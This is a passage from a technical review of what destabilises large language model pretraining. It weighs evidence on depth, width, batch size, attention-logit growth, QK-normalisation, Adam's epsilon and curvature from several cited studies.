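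In the DeepMind sweeps, the scheme kept the best nominal learning rate the same as models grew, as intended, but it neither lowered the loss nor reduced sensitivity to the learning rate. A fuller version also changes how some weights are initialised and how attention scores are scaled. Models trained with this version and query-key normalisation did not diverge even at a learning rate of 1, but at the best rate the fuller version did no better than the simple one on the largest model. Wortsman and colleagues point out that high sensitivity matters less in practice if the best learning rate is known in advance.

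### Later tests of depth and width

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test, in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They provoked instability by inserting random tokens into clean text instead of using a high learning rate. They ran each configuration with 20 random seeds and counted the runs that diverged, meaning the loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. None of their models diverged on clean text with the same settings.

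| Models | Layers | Width | Parameters | Divergence on noisy data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wider only | 10 | 1,024 to 4,096 | 0.54 to 3.4 billion | changed little |
| Deeper only | 5 to 35 | 2,048 | 1.1 to 2.5 billion | rose sharply |
| Both | 5 to 20 | 1,024 to 4,096 | 0.48 to 5.2 billion | rose |

The deepest model diverged in 3 of its 20 runs (15%) when only 5% of its tokens were noise. It had fewer parameters than the widest model, so parameter count can't explain the difference between them. Repeating the runs with different seeds also makes this evidence stronger than a comparison of single runs. In one example, two of four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model diverged, even though the runs differed only in their seed.

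The design may understate the effect of width. Zhang and colleagues used µParam with a base width of 256, so the hidden layers of their widest model trained at a quarter of the learning rate of those in their narrowest. They made no comparable adjustment for depth. Their experiment therefore shows that depth is more dangerous than width when the learning rate is adjusted for width, but not that width is harmless.

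Widening a model can bring it close to instability if the learning rate isn't adjusted for width. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) kept depth at 8 layers and widened models until they had 26.8 billion parameters. With a version of Adam that, like Adafactor, also multiplies each step by the current magnitude of the parameters, the best learning rate for the largest models was close to the highest stable one, so a rate set slightly too high could make them unstable.

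*Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida, 2026) used a different measure, local sensitivity, and found that it neither rose nor fell consistently with width in GPT models that also used µParam. The paper estimated local sensitivity as the slope of the loss curve where it is flattest, so failures at extreme learning rates hardly affect the estimate.

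Depth can affect stability even when it barely changes the best learning rate. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) compares GPT-2 models of seven depths and the same width. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.004 was best for the shallow models but made the deeper ones unstable, and the best rate for the deeper models was slightly lower. With Muon, nearly the same rate was best at every depth. This suggests that depth is a risk factor particularly under AdamW.

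The position of the normalisation layers also affects stability. Pre-norm networks normalise each block's input, while post-norm networks normalise the sum of the block's input and output. *Transforming Rank* (2026) trained image classifiers of both kinds and looked for the highest learning rate at which they still learned. In one configuration, this limit fell from 0.01 to 0.00003 for post-norm networks as depth grew. Pre-norm networks learned at every rate up to 0.01, whatever their depth.

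The DeepMind models are pre-norm, and depth still raised their sensitivity. This is compatible with the image experiment, which only tested learning rates up to 0.01, while the DeepMind sweep went 30 times higher. Pre-norm designs probably shift instability to higher learning rates without removing it.

Deep models can still train well. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) studied models that mix attention with another kind of sequence layer, and chose the best learning rate separately at each depth. Loss kept falling as depth rose to 32 layers, but the runs lasted only 2,000 steps, which is too short to reveal a late divergence.

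### Batch size

Wortsman and colleagues increased the batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and 1,024. They kept the total amount of text constant, so the runs with 1,024 sequences per batch took 25,000 steps, a quarter as many as the runs with 256. The curves of loss against learning rate hardly changed with batch size.

That design changes both the batch size and the number of steps. The team argues that the number of steps doesn't matter, because runs of 50,000 and 200,000 steps at the default batch size gave the same sensitivity as runs of 100,000. Those runs cover the step count used with the doubled batch, but the quadrupled batch ran for fewer steps than any of them.

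The bigger weakness is the range of batch sizes tested. The largest batch held 524,288 tokens, while the production runs in *K2-Horizon* used between 8.4 and 33.6 million, or 16 to 64 times as many. Meta's theory is that instability comes from batches so large that successive gradients are nearly the same. Quadrupling a batch only halves the noise in the gradient, whereas going from the DeepMind default to the largest K2-Horizon batch would cut it by a factor of 16. The experiment is good evidence that batch size has little effect between 0.1 and 0.5 million tokens, but it barely tests Meta's claim.

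Chen and colleagues, who reused the DeepMind recipe, did find that batch size had an effect at this scale, but in the opposite direction from Meta's theory. In preliminary experiments, smaller batches made late divergence happen sooner, so the team used batches of 131,072 tokens instead of their usual 262,144 to study it.

### Attention logits

The DeepMind team traced many of its failures to one quantity. In an attention layer, each token produces a query vector and a key vector. To decide how much token i should draw from token j, the layer computes an attention logit:

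zᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₕ

where dₕ is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax function then turns each token's logits into weights that add up to 1. If two logits differ by 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. If they differ by 10, the larger one takes 99.995%. When logits reach the thousands, each token in effect attends to one other token and ignores the rest. An image model with 22 billion parameters had already failed in this way before Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the problem in small language models.

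The DeepMind team suspects that attention logits grow first because each logit depends on two weight matrices, one for queries and one for keys. If all the weights double, most of the numbers in the network double, but the attention logits quadruple. High learning rates make weights grow, so the logits grow even faster. The team found that queries and keys became longer but not better aligned, which fits this explanation, and Zhang and colleagues later found the same. The logits also blew up when the team replaced the softmax with a different function, so the softmax isn't the cause.

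Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key before the dot product so that a typical entry has size 1. A vector with dₕ entries then has length √dₕ, and a logit can't exceed √dₕ, apart from a learned scale factor. For vectors with 64 entries, the limit is 8. Without this normalisation, the highest usable learning rate fell as models grew. A model with 1.2 billion parameters that used it trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

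The team also repeated its depth and width comparison without the normalisation. Logits then blew up more often in larger models, whether the extra parameters came from depth or width. The finding that depth is worse than width comes from models trained with the normalisation.

#### Predicting a failure before it happened

Wortsman and colleagues recorded the largest logit in the first layer at step 2,000 for several model sizes and learning rates. Every run in which it exceeded 10,000 later diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to this logit as a function of model size. From the curve for a rate of 0.01, they predicted that the logit would exceed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without query-key normalisation, and it diverged, with a logit close to the predicted value.

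To test whether large logits cause instability or are only a symptom of it, the DeepMind researchers forced the logits to chosen values in a model with 10 million parameters. Loss worsened at around 1,000, and by 10,000 the model did worse than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone. The forecast is a single success, and its models grew deeper and wider together, so it supports a link between size and instability but can't separate the effects of depth and width.

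Zhang and colleagues reproduced the threshold with 20 seeds per setting. In their shorter runs, they measured logits at step 1,000 and found that the threshold for failures caused by high learning rates was about 4,000, both for dense models of 0.54, 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters and for a mixture-of-experts model. Failures caused by noisy data began at about 1,800, so the logit can help an engineer tell the two causes apart. Query-key normalisation prevented every noise-induced divergence, even at a noise level where all 20 runs without it had failed.

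#### Later work on query-key normalisation

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) says QK-normalisation is widely used in modern large models. It argues that the technique discards useful information, because the length of a token's query vector controls how sharply the token attends to others. Its alternative keeps some of that information and reached a lower loss in models from 190 million to 7 billion parameters. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists other remedies, such as clipping the weights whenever logits exceed a set limit.

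How queries and keys are normalised matters with newer optimisers. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with Muon whose logits kept growing even though it normalised its queries and keys. It normalised them across all attention heads together, which allowed a few heads to dominate. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth. Wortsman and colleagues had used the per-head form by default because it gave slightly better results.

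Normalisation brings little benefit when the learning rate is low. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), a 360-million-parameter model did slightly better without normalisation at a learning rate of 0.00003. At 0.001, the same model without normalisation had loss spikes and ended with a loss of 6.3. Ishikawa and colleagues found that normalisation widens the range of usable learning rates in GPT models, though it raised the loss in one variant of their experiment.

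### Gradients that shrink towards ε

Wortsman and colleagues then looked for problems that might appear only in still larger models. They tracked the root mean square of the gradient's entries. In the first feed-forward layer, and in other layers they checked, it fell as models grew and as the learning rate rose. For the largest model at the highest rate, it was about the size of Adam's ε, where Adam's steps start to shrink.

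In the 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and prevented the gradients from collapsing. Raising ε to 10⁻⁶ made the loss diverge.

In their explanation, each layer adds to the vector that runs through the model, so the vector gets larger with depth. It also grows with the learning rate. A normalisation step at the end divides the vector by its own size. The gradient is divided by the same size when it passes back through that step, so doubling the size of the vector halves the gradient reaching the layers below.

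In Meta's theory, gradients also fall below ε, but the frozen layers cause a spike when their gradients suddenly recover. In the DeepMind experiments, the shrinking gradients did the damage directly, because parameters stopped receiving useful updates.

A learning rate of 0.3 is far higher than usual for a model of that size, so the benefit of a smaller ε may not carry over to ordinary training. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* tested this at the best learning rate for each model, with up to 26.8 billion parameters. Under the standard set-up and µParam, neither a smaller ε nor one adjusted for each layer changed the results compared with an ε of 10⁻⁹. Two less common parameterisations did improve, and more so in larger models. An ε that was too small made training unstable.

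Other work suggests that ε will matter for larger models. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) raised ε to imitate the effect of models too large for its training budget, and found that updates began to vanish as models grew if every layer used the same fixed ε. *Don't be lazy* (2025) proposes dividing ε in the hidden layers by depth times width. Applying the depth part of this rule widened the range of starting ε values that gave competitive results.

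### From slow divergence to spikes

All of the DeepMind comparisons concern slow divergence, so the result on depth doesn't directly show that deeper models have more loss spikes. Zhang and colleagues also distinguished spikes from divergence, and counted a run as stable if its loss spiked and quickly recovered.

When Chen and colleagues used the recipe on models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all with query-key normalisation, it produced both brief spikes and slow divergence. Query-key normalisation therefore removes one source of instability but leaves others.

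The best evidence that attention also matters for spikes in large runs comes from Marin, an open-source project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and about 34 million tokens per batch. The model had no query-key normalisation at first, and it spiked much more often than the project's earlier 8-billion-parameter model. The team clipped gradients more tightly, limited the size of updates and skipped suspicious steps, which made the spikes milder but did not stop them. By step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimiser's state helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to Muon also failed.

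The team then added query-key normalisation to the model saved at step 80,000 and continued training. The loss jumped once and recovered within about 10 billion tokens (roughly 300 steps), and the spikes disappeared. The restart also included a new 1,000-step warm-up, but earlier restarts had failed, so the normalisation is more likely to have stopped the spikes.

However, an earlier Marin trial run of a 70-billion-parameter model was stable without the normalisation despite being more than twice as large, so the results don't fit a simple rule based on size.

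## Why depth should matter: gradients and curvature in deep stacks

In both the DeepMind sweeps and the noisy-data experiments, adding layers destabilised training more than widening them did. A likely reason is that the gradient passes through the layers in sequence, so their effects on it multiply. One group of researchers used this idea to work out how large gradients can get and how to keep them small, and the resulting remedy worked in a model with 13 billion parameters. Another group measured how the curvature of the loss changes with depth. Of the two, only the curvature study trained models of different depths to compare them, and it used a learning rate 20 times the usual one.

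### How a product over layers grows

A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of the layer's output changes when each entry of its input changes slightly. Training computes gradients backwards from the loss, multiplying by each layer's Jacobian on the way, so the gradient at the first layer is the gradient at the last layer times the product of all the Jacobians in between. We measure a Jacobian's size by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector.

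If each layer multiplies the gradient by 1.05, the gradient grows about 5-fold over 32 layers and about 190-fold over 108, the depth of Meta's largest run. If each layer instead multiplies it by 0.95, about a fifth of the gradient is left after 32 layers and about 1/250 after 108, which is the vanishing-gradient problem in Meta's theory. The number of these factors depends only on depth, though width can change their size.

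Transformers have a safeguard against this called the residual connection, or shortcut, which carries each layer's input through unchanged and adds the layer's output to it. The factor along the shortcut is exactly 1, so only the layers' own contributions can push the product away from 1.

Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) measured what happens when the shortcut loses this property in *mHC*. They studied hyper-connections, which replace the single shortcut with several parallel streams and mix them with a learned matrix at every layer. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of these matrices amplified signals up to 3,000 times, and the loss surged around step 12,000. Training became stable after they forced the rows and columns of each matrix to sum to 1, which stops the product from amplifying the signal.

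A growing product doesn't always destabilize training. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) tested DeepSeek's constraint in a 28-layer model and found that the product still grew with depth because small errors in the column sums accumulated, but the gradient norm stayed low and stable.

### Small sub-layers and a large shortcut

Ordinary transformers pass the shortcut through unchanged, so any gradient growth has to come from the sub-layers, the attention and feed-forward halves of each layer. In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) looked for an upper bound on the gradient's size. In their preliminary experiments, the loss tended to spike when the gradient norm suddenly grew, and they assumed that keeping gradients small would prevent spikes.

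The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, so

gradient norm at the first layer ≤ gradient norm at the last layer × product of all sub-layer Jacobian norms

For a feed-forward sub-layer, they bound the Jacobian norm in three steps:

1. The shortcut contributes exactly 1.
2. The feed-forward network multiplies its input by two weight matrices. If the activation function between them is ignored, the network's norm is at most the product of the two matrices' norms. For random entries with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, this is about σ₁σ₂(√d + √d_f)², where d_f is the width inside the feed-forward network.
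3. The normalisation before the network divides the vector by σₓ, the standard deviation of the vector's entries, so it multiplies the gradient by 1/σₓ.

Together these give

Jacobian norm ≤ 1 + (σ₁σ₂ / σₓ) × (√d + √d_f)²

The attention sub-layer has a bound of the same form. Both bounds approach 1 when the weights inside the sub-layers are small and the vector on the shortcut is large, conditions that Takase and colleagues call small sub-layers and a large shortcut.

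The usual initialisation for language models meets the condition on sub-layers. It draws weights with a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), then divides the output matrix of each sub-layer by √(2L), where L is the depth. In a 24-layer model, this makes the weights in those matrices about 7 times smaller.

The same recipe does not meet the shortcut condition, because it also gives the token embeddings a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), which is 0.020 at width 1,024 and 0.013 at width 2,304. Near the input, where the shortcut holds little besides the embedding, the formula for a 24-layer model gives a factor of up to 27 at width 1,024 and 40 at width 2,304. Multiplying the embeddings by √d, as the original 2017 transformer did, raises their standard deviation to 0.63 and reduces the factor to 1.8.

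These factors are worst cases. Even a factor of 1.8 per layer would multiply the gradient by more than a million over 24 layers, yet the models with scaled embeddings trained without spikes. The bound is so loose because a vector that one layer stretches the most is rarely one that the next layer also stretches the most.

### How initialisation can cancel depth

Dividing by √(2L) makes each layer's initial contribution smaller in deeper models. Some models use a stronger rule that scales the output matrices in proportion to 1/L. The table shows how each rule would affect a product that grows by 5% per layer over 32 layers.

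| Growth per layer | 32 layers | 80 layers | 108 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% at every depth | 4.8 | 50 | 194 |
| Falls as 1/√L | 4.8 | 12 | 18 |
| Falls as 1/L | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

With the 1/L rule, depth has almost no effect on the product at the start of training. The 1/√L rule may also be enough. If the layers' contributions point in unrelated directions, their squares add up, so dividing each by √L keeps the total constant as depth grows. The middle row instead assumes that all the contributions stretch the gradient in the same direction.

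The growth per layer can also change within a single model. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes how the vector on the shortcut gets longer as each layer adds to it. Early in training, its length can grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. By the formula above, a longer vector brings the factor closer to 1 in later layers. If layer number ℓ multiplied the gradient by 1 + 0.5/ℓ, the product would be about 6 over 32 layers and only 12 over 108. Later layers can offset this by producing larger outputs, so the true growth probably lies between this pattern and growth at a constant rate.

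### What the Spike No More experiments varied

Takase and colleagues trained models of three sizes on web text, each with the default embeddings and with scaled ones.

| Model | Layers | Width | Batch (tokens) | Default embeddings | Scaled embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 1.1 million | spikes at 5 × 10⁻⁴, none at 10⁻⁴ | no spikes |
| 1.7B | 24 | 2,304 | 1.1 million | more spikes at 5 × 10⁻⁴, failed at 10⁻³ | no spikes at 5 × 10⁻⁴, trained at 10⁻³ |
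| 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 2.1 million | failed at 3 × 10⁻⁴, trained at 10⁻⁴ | trained at both rates |

In the failed 13B run, the loss began to rise around step 10,000 and the gradients became too large for training to continue, even though the run used a β₂ of 0.95, a common precaution against instability. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the 13B models with default and scaled embeddings reached about the same perplexity on a test set of Wikipedia articles, 15.1 and 15.3 respectively. Scaled embeddings helped by making it possible to train at the higher rate, where the model reached 14.5.

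The team tested each condition separately in the two smaller models. Spikes appeared without the division by √(2L), even with scaled embeddings, and were more frequent when both conditions failed. Normalising the embeddings worked as well as scaling them. Shrinking only the gradient of the embedding layer, which had helped in an earlier model with 130 billion parameters, didn't stop the spikes. These results support the conditions well, at least for the first 35,000 steps.

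They provide much less evidence about depth. The 350M and 1.7B models both have 24 layers, so the wider model's extra spikes can't come from depth. Takase and colleagues attribute the spikes to the embeddings, whose initial size shrinks as width grows. The 13B model is deeper, but it is also wider and has a larger batch, a different β₂ and different learning rates, so it doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The clearest experimental support for the theory, which is built on a product over layers, therefore comes from comparing models of different widths.

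Sequence length also affected stability. The team trained the 350M model on sequences of 128 to 2,048 tokens, keeping the number of tokens per batch constant, and saw spikes only at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Early in training, attention averages over more tokens in a longer sequence, so its outputs are smaller and the shortcut grows less. Two runs with the same depth, width and number of tokens per batch can therefore differ in stability.

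### When layers line up during training

Initialisation controls only the start of training. In *Mean Mode Screaming*, Lu (2026) trained an image generator with 400 transformer layers and initialised the output matrices of every sub-layer to zero, so that at first no layer added anything to the shortcut. The loss fell normally for thousands of steps, then returned close to its starting level within a few updates and never recovered. In one run, the gradient spiked at step 3,400, when the gradients from different positions in the sequence added up instead of cancelling. This made the gradient norms of some output matrices about 13 times larger than if those gradients had been unrelated.

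Lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse. Shrinking every layer's contribution with a learned multiplier prevented it but slowed learning. Lu's remedy, which treats the average over positions separately from the differences between them, kept even a 1,000-layer model stable. The experiment shows that a good start doesn't protect a very deep model for long. But Lu trained no shallow model for comparison and used post-norm, the less stable of the two common designs, so it is unclear how much depth contributed to the failure.

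In language models, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, studied how layers come to amplify each other. They tracked two quantities before training failed. The first is the stable rank of a weight matrix, which measures how evenly the matrix stretches different directions:

stable rank = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest singular value)²

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its natural axes. A matrix with 100 equal singular values has a stable rank of 100. If one of them becomes ten times as large as the others, the stable rank falls to about 2. If the overall size of the matrix stays fixed, its largest stretch also becomes about 7 times greater.

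The other quantity is the alignment a between neighbouring layers. It is the cosine of the angle between the direction in which one layer's output is most stretched and the direction that the next layer stretches most. If every layer's Jacobian has a norm of at least M, the norm of the whole product is at least

(aM)ᴸ / a

This bound is a lower limit, unlike the one in *Spike No More*, so when it is large the product must be large. With M = 1.2 and a = 0.9, the product is at least 7 over 24 layers and at least 4,500 over 108. If a is 0.8 instead, aM is below 1 and the limit shrinks with depth, so it doesn't guarantee a large product. Ren and colleagues present the condition as sufficient for large gradients, not as necessary for every failure.

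In a 5-million-parameter model, the stable rank dropped sharply around step 20,000, before gradients exploded, and alignment also rose. To test whether low stable rank was a cause, the team reset the singular values of the weight matrices to be equal every 100 steps, while keeping each matrix's overall size. This prevented failure in four models, with up to 3 billion parameters, that all failed under ordinary AdamW. In the two smallest models, resetting only the attention matrices was enough, but resetting only the feed-forward matrices wasn't. This fits the DeepMind and Marin evidence that attention is a common source of instability.

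The four models don't isolate the effect of depth. The two smallest had 24 and 28 layers and failed after about 30,000 and 50,000 steps. The two largest had 16 layers and failed after about 2,000 and 3,000 steps, but they also differed in width, learning rate and initialisation. The smallest model shows that even a very small model can become unstable. It had 24 layers of width 48, or about 0.7 million parameters by the formula 12 × L × d².

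### From gradients to curvature

Adam cancels the size of a steady gradient, so preconditioned curvature, which has a stability threshold of about 38/η, links depth to instability more directly than gradient size does.

To connect the two, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, use a standard bound on the curvature of the loss:

steepest curvature ≤ constant × (largest sensitivity of the output to the weights)²

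The sensitivity is bounded by a product of layer Jacobians, so the curvature bound grows as the square of that product. With a factor of 1.05 per layer, the bound rises 23-fold over 32 layers and about 38,000-fold over 108. Adam offsets part of this growth. If the product doubles, curvature could quadruple while the gradients double, and therefore Adam's divisor doubles too, so preconditioned curvature would only double.

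This is only a rough argument, because the bound is an upper limit. Ramasinghe and colleagues say it isn't enough to conclude that curvature must rise with depth, since shortcuts and normalisation can keep the true curvature far below it, but a corollary in their appendix states the conclusion without this caveat. The bound is weaker still after preconditioning, because it divides the curvature by the smallest entry of Adam's divisor. For a parameter whose gradients have vanished, that entry is close to ε, or 10⁻⁸, which would make the bound 100 million times larger. Whether curvature actually rises with depth therefore has to be measured.

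### Measuring curvature during training

The full table of second derivatives for a billion-parameter model would have a billion rows and a billion columns, making it far too large to store. Power iteration finds the steepest curvature without storing the table. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the table and rescales the result to length 1, so the vector gradually turns towards the direction of steepest curvature. Each multiplication takes roughly as much compute as two backward passes through the network.

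The number of repetitions needed depends on how much steeper the steepest direction is than the next one. With curvatures of 20 and 1, one multiplication cuts the unwanted component 20-fold relative to the wanted one, but with curvatures of 20 and 18, five multiplications cut it by only about 40%. When the curvatures are this close, a random starting vector would need many steps, because in a billion dimensions it has almost no component along the steepest direction.

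Ramasinghe and colleagues start instead from the direction they found at the previous training step. In a 4-layer model small enough for an exact calculation, the steepest direction usually turned by less than 6 degrees between steps. Five multiplications per step from the previous direction gave an accurate estimate, better than 20 from a random start. They checked the method against the exact calculation only at 4 layers, so its accuracy in deeper models is an extrapolation.

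### Curvature at 8, 16 and 32 layers

With this tool, the team trained models of 8, 16 and 32 layers at a peak learning rate of 0.008. Curvature stayed low and steady in the 8-layer model, which trained normally. In the two deeper models, curvature spiked during the learning-rate warm-up and crossed the stability threshold, and training diverged.

This is direct evidence that depth raises preconditioned curvature, but the model sizes are odd. At a fixed width, each extra layer adds the same number of parameters. Going from 8 to 16 layers added 0.36 billion, so going from 16 to 32 should add about 0.7 billion, for a total of 1.7 billion. The stated size is 3 billion. The default width for the paper's experiments is 2,048, which gives these sizes if the input and output embedding tables are separate:

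| Layers | Stated size | Size at width 2,048 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 640M | 0.61B | stable |
| 16 | 1B | 1.0B | diverged |
| 32 | 3B | 1.8B | diverged |

The stated sizes of the two shallower models fit a width of 2,048. The 32-layer model would need a width of about 2,700 to reach 3 billion parameters, so either it was wider or its stated size is wrong. The safest comparison is therefore between the 8-layer and 16-layer models, where depth doubled at an apparently fixed width and training became unstable. The parameter count also rose, but the noisy-data experiments make depth the more likely cause.

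The learning rate also limits what the result means for ordinary training. The experiment used 0.008, which is 20 times the 0.0004 that Ramasinghe and colleagues describe as a commonly adopted peak rate for models of this kind. The higher rate lowers the stability threshold from 95,000 to 4,750. Their 16-layer model trained normally at 0.0004. Like the DeepMind sweeps, the experiment shows which model fails first under stress. If preconditioned curvature grew by 5% per layer, about 60 more layers would raise it 20-fold and cause the same failure at the common learning rate, but the team gives no growth rate per layer.

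The timing also differs from Meta's account. The curvature spikes came during warm-up, while the rising learning rate was lowering the threshold. In a 16-layer model followed for longer, curvature later settled into a narrow band. Larger curvature tends to bring larger gradients, which increase Adam's divisor and so reduce the preconditioned curvature. This correction lags behind sudden changes, so it can't stop every spike. Depth-driven curvature is therefore a good explanation for failures early in training but a weaker one for Meta's spikes, which became more frequent late in training.

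### Unlocking layers gradually

If depth raises curvature, a model could start shallow and add layers once the learning rate has passed its peak. Ramasinghe and colleagues call this architecture warm-up. A 16-layer model trains with 8 active layers during the 2,000-step warm-up, then unlocks the other 8 in four groups, 500 steps apart. A locked layer's weights are all zero except those of its normalisation, so it passes its input through unchanged.

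The team compared this with an unmodified model and three methods that limit attention logits. All the models had 16 layers and 1 billion parameters, and were trained at a learning rate of 0.008. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Training text | Unmodified | QK-normalisation | QK-clipping | Soft cap on logits | Architecture warm-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
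| FineWeb | diverged | 49.9 | diverged | 51.4 | 25.0 |
| DCLM | 165.6 | 61.6 | diverged | 43.4 | 22.6 |
| OLMo-Mix | diverged | diverged | diverged | diverged | 18.5 |

Gradual unlocking was the only method that trained successfully on all three datasets, but its advantage shrank with more training. In a run on 25 billion tokens of FineWeb, it reached a perplexity of 18.4, compared with 20.3 for QK-normalisation, and the gap in loss fell from 0.69 to 0.10. At the common learning rate of 0.0004, a model with gradual unlocking and no learning-rate warm-up did about as well as a standard model with warm-up.

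The method makes these results hard to interpret, because a layer can't start learning if all its weight matrices are exactly zero. The gradient of the feed-forward network's output matrix is proportional to the network's hidden values, which are zero because the input matrix is zero. The gradient of the input matrix is proportional to the output matrix, which is also zero. The same holds for attention, so Adam's updates to these matrices would stay at zero after unlocking.

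Ramasinghe and colleagues write that the new weights move smoothly away from zero, so their code may differ from the description, for example by adding a little noise. If the code matches the description, the "16-layer" model with architecture warm-up was in effect an 8-layer model throughout. The results in the table would then be further evidence that shallow models tolerate high learning rates, but wouldn't show that gradual unlocking makes a deep model stable.

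## Batch size: evidence in both directions

Batch size only changes how noisy each gradient is, whereas depth can raise curvature directly, because each added layer contributes another factor to the product that forms the gradient. There are good theoretical reasons to expect gradient noise both to stabilize training and to destabilize it. Experiments also disagree, partly because teams that change the batch size usually also change the learning rate, the number of steps or Adam's β₂.

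### How noise falls as the batch grows

Averaging B independent sequences cuts the noise in a gradient by a factor of √B. If G is the gradient averaged over all the training data, then

size of noise / size of G = √(φ / B)

φ = (variance of one sequence's gradient, summed over all parameters) / (size of G)²

The gradient noise scale φ is the batch size at which the noise is as large as G. *COPUS* estimates φ during training and uses it to choose the batch size.

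φ also determines how alike two successive gradients are. If the model hardly moves between two steps, both gradients contain the same G plus independent noise, and the cosine of the angle between them is about B / (B + φ). The table shows what happens if φ is 1,024 sequences, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Sequences per batch | Noise relative to G | Cosine between successive gradients |
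| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 256 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 65,536 | 0.125 | 0.98 |

The DeepMind sweep found that batch size had almost no effect, but it covered only 256 to 1,024 sequences. With this φ, the cosine between successive gradients would have risen only from 0.2 to 0.5 over that range. Meta's largest run used 65,536 samples per batch, which would make successive gradients nearly identical.

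φ typically grows during training, so at a fixed batch size the gradients of the whole model agree less as a run goes on. Meta's spikes, however, became more frequent late in training. Both can be true if the agreement is confined to a few frozen layers, as Meta's theory supposes, but a single φ for the whole model can't test that.

### Why larger batches could be less stable

In Meta's theory, large batches are dangerous because Adam takes a full-sized step for every parameter in a layer when successive gradients agree. Cohen and colleagues found a separate reason in their 2022 work on Adam. In full-batch training, preconditioned curvature settles at the 38/η threshold. When they trained an image classifier at three smaller batch sizes, curvature rose almost to the threshold with the largest batch and settled lower as the batch shrank.

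They saw the same pattern in a transformer for translation, with batch sizes of 1,024 and 10,240. The learning rate rose over the first 40,000 steps, so the threshold kept falling. Curvature followed the threshold down closely with the larger batch and stayed a little below it with the smaller one.

Adam's divisor, roughly the square root of the average squared gradient, helps explain this. For a single parameter, the average squared gradient is g² + σ²/B, where g is the parameter's average gradient, σ is the standard deviation of its single-sequence gradients, and B is the batch size. When noise dominates, the divisor is close to σ/√B, so a batch four times as large halves the divisor and doubles the preconditioned curvature without changing the loss surface.

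Suppose a parameter has a curvature of 0.1 and a σ of 10⁻⁴, with a much smaller average gradient. Its preconditioned curvature is about 16,000 with 256 sequences per batch and about 250,000 with 65,536. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the threshold is 380,000. Noise keeps this parameter well below the threshold at the smaller batch size, and the larger batch removes most of that margin. The effect levels off once the batch is large enough that the average gradient outweighs the noise.

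### Why smaller batches could be less stable

Another possible explanation for the gap between curvature and 38/η that Cohen and colleagues found at small batch sizes is that noise lowers the curvature at which training becomes unstable, as earlier researchers had suggested for plain SGD. A small-batch run would then be as close to its own threshold as a large-batch run, and its distance from 38/η would be a poor measure of its safety.

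This can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, give the highest stable learning rate, γ, for SGD on a form of linear regression. If λᵢ is the curvature along direction i, then γ solves

(1/B) × sum over i of [γλᵢ / (2 − γλᵢ)] = 1

The formula holds when the batch is much smaller than the square root of the number of parameters. With 10,000 directions that all have curvature 1, it gives a highest stable learning rate of γ = 2B / (10,000 + B), where B is the batch size. That rate is 0.0002 with one example per batch and 0.0016 with eight, compared with 2 when every step uses all the data.

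Small batches have such a low limit because a single example's loss curves much more sharply than the average loss. Here, one example's loss has a curvature of about 10,000 along the direction of its own input, while the average loss over all examples has a curvature of 1. Averaging B examples reduces the 10,000 to about 10,000/B.

The formula also shows why adjusting the learning rate may not be enough to offset a smaller batch. Many teams scale the learning rate with √B, which halves it when the batch shrinks from eight examples to two. In this regression, the same change cuts the highest stable learning rate to a quarter, so the small-batch run ends up closer to its limit.

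Tian and Paquette also simulated runs near the limit with eight examples per batch. The loss spiked with both SGD and Adam when a few directions accounted for most of the variance in the data. In the spiky setting, the largest component of the input accounted for about 53% of the variance. In a comparison setting, it accounted for less than 1%, and raising the learning rate made the loss diverge without spiking first.

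These simulations all used the same batch size, so the evidence on batch size comes from the formula, which covers SGD but not Adam. Small batches cause a further problem under Adam, because its estimate of the gradient's typical size (the second moment) is based on less text.

### Spikes in models of molecules

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* describes MIST, a family of models that learn to fill in missing symbols in molecules written as text. The largest has 28 layers and 1.8 billion parameters. With larger batches and longer runs, the loss sometimes jumped and never recovered by itself. The team tried a range of architectures and training settings to find the cause.

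| Change | Effect on spikes |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller batch | came earlier |
| More layers | none below 10 layers, then more likely with depth |
| Much lower learning rate | disappeared, but the model learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss |
| More weight decay | came later |
| Higher numerical precision, different hardware, different tokeniser | no change |
| Smaller initial weights | no improvement |
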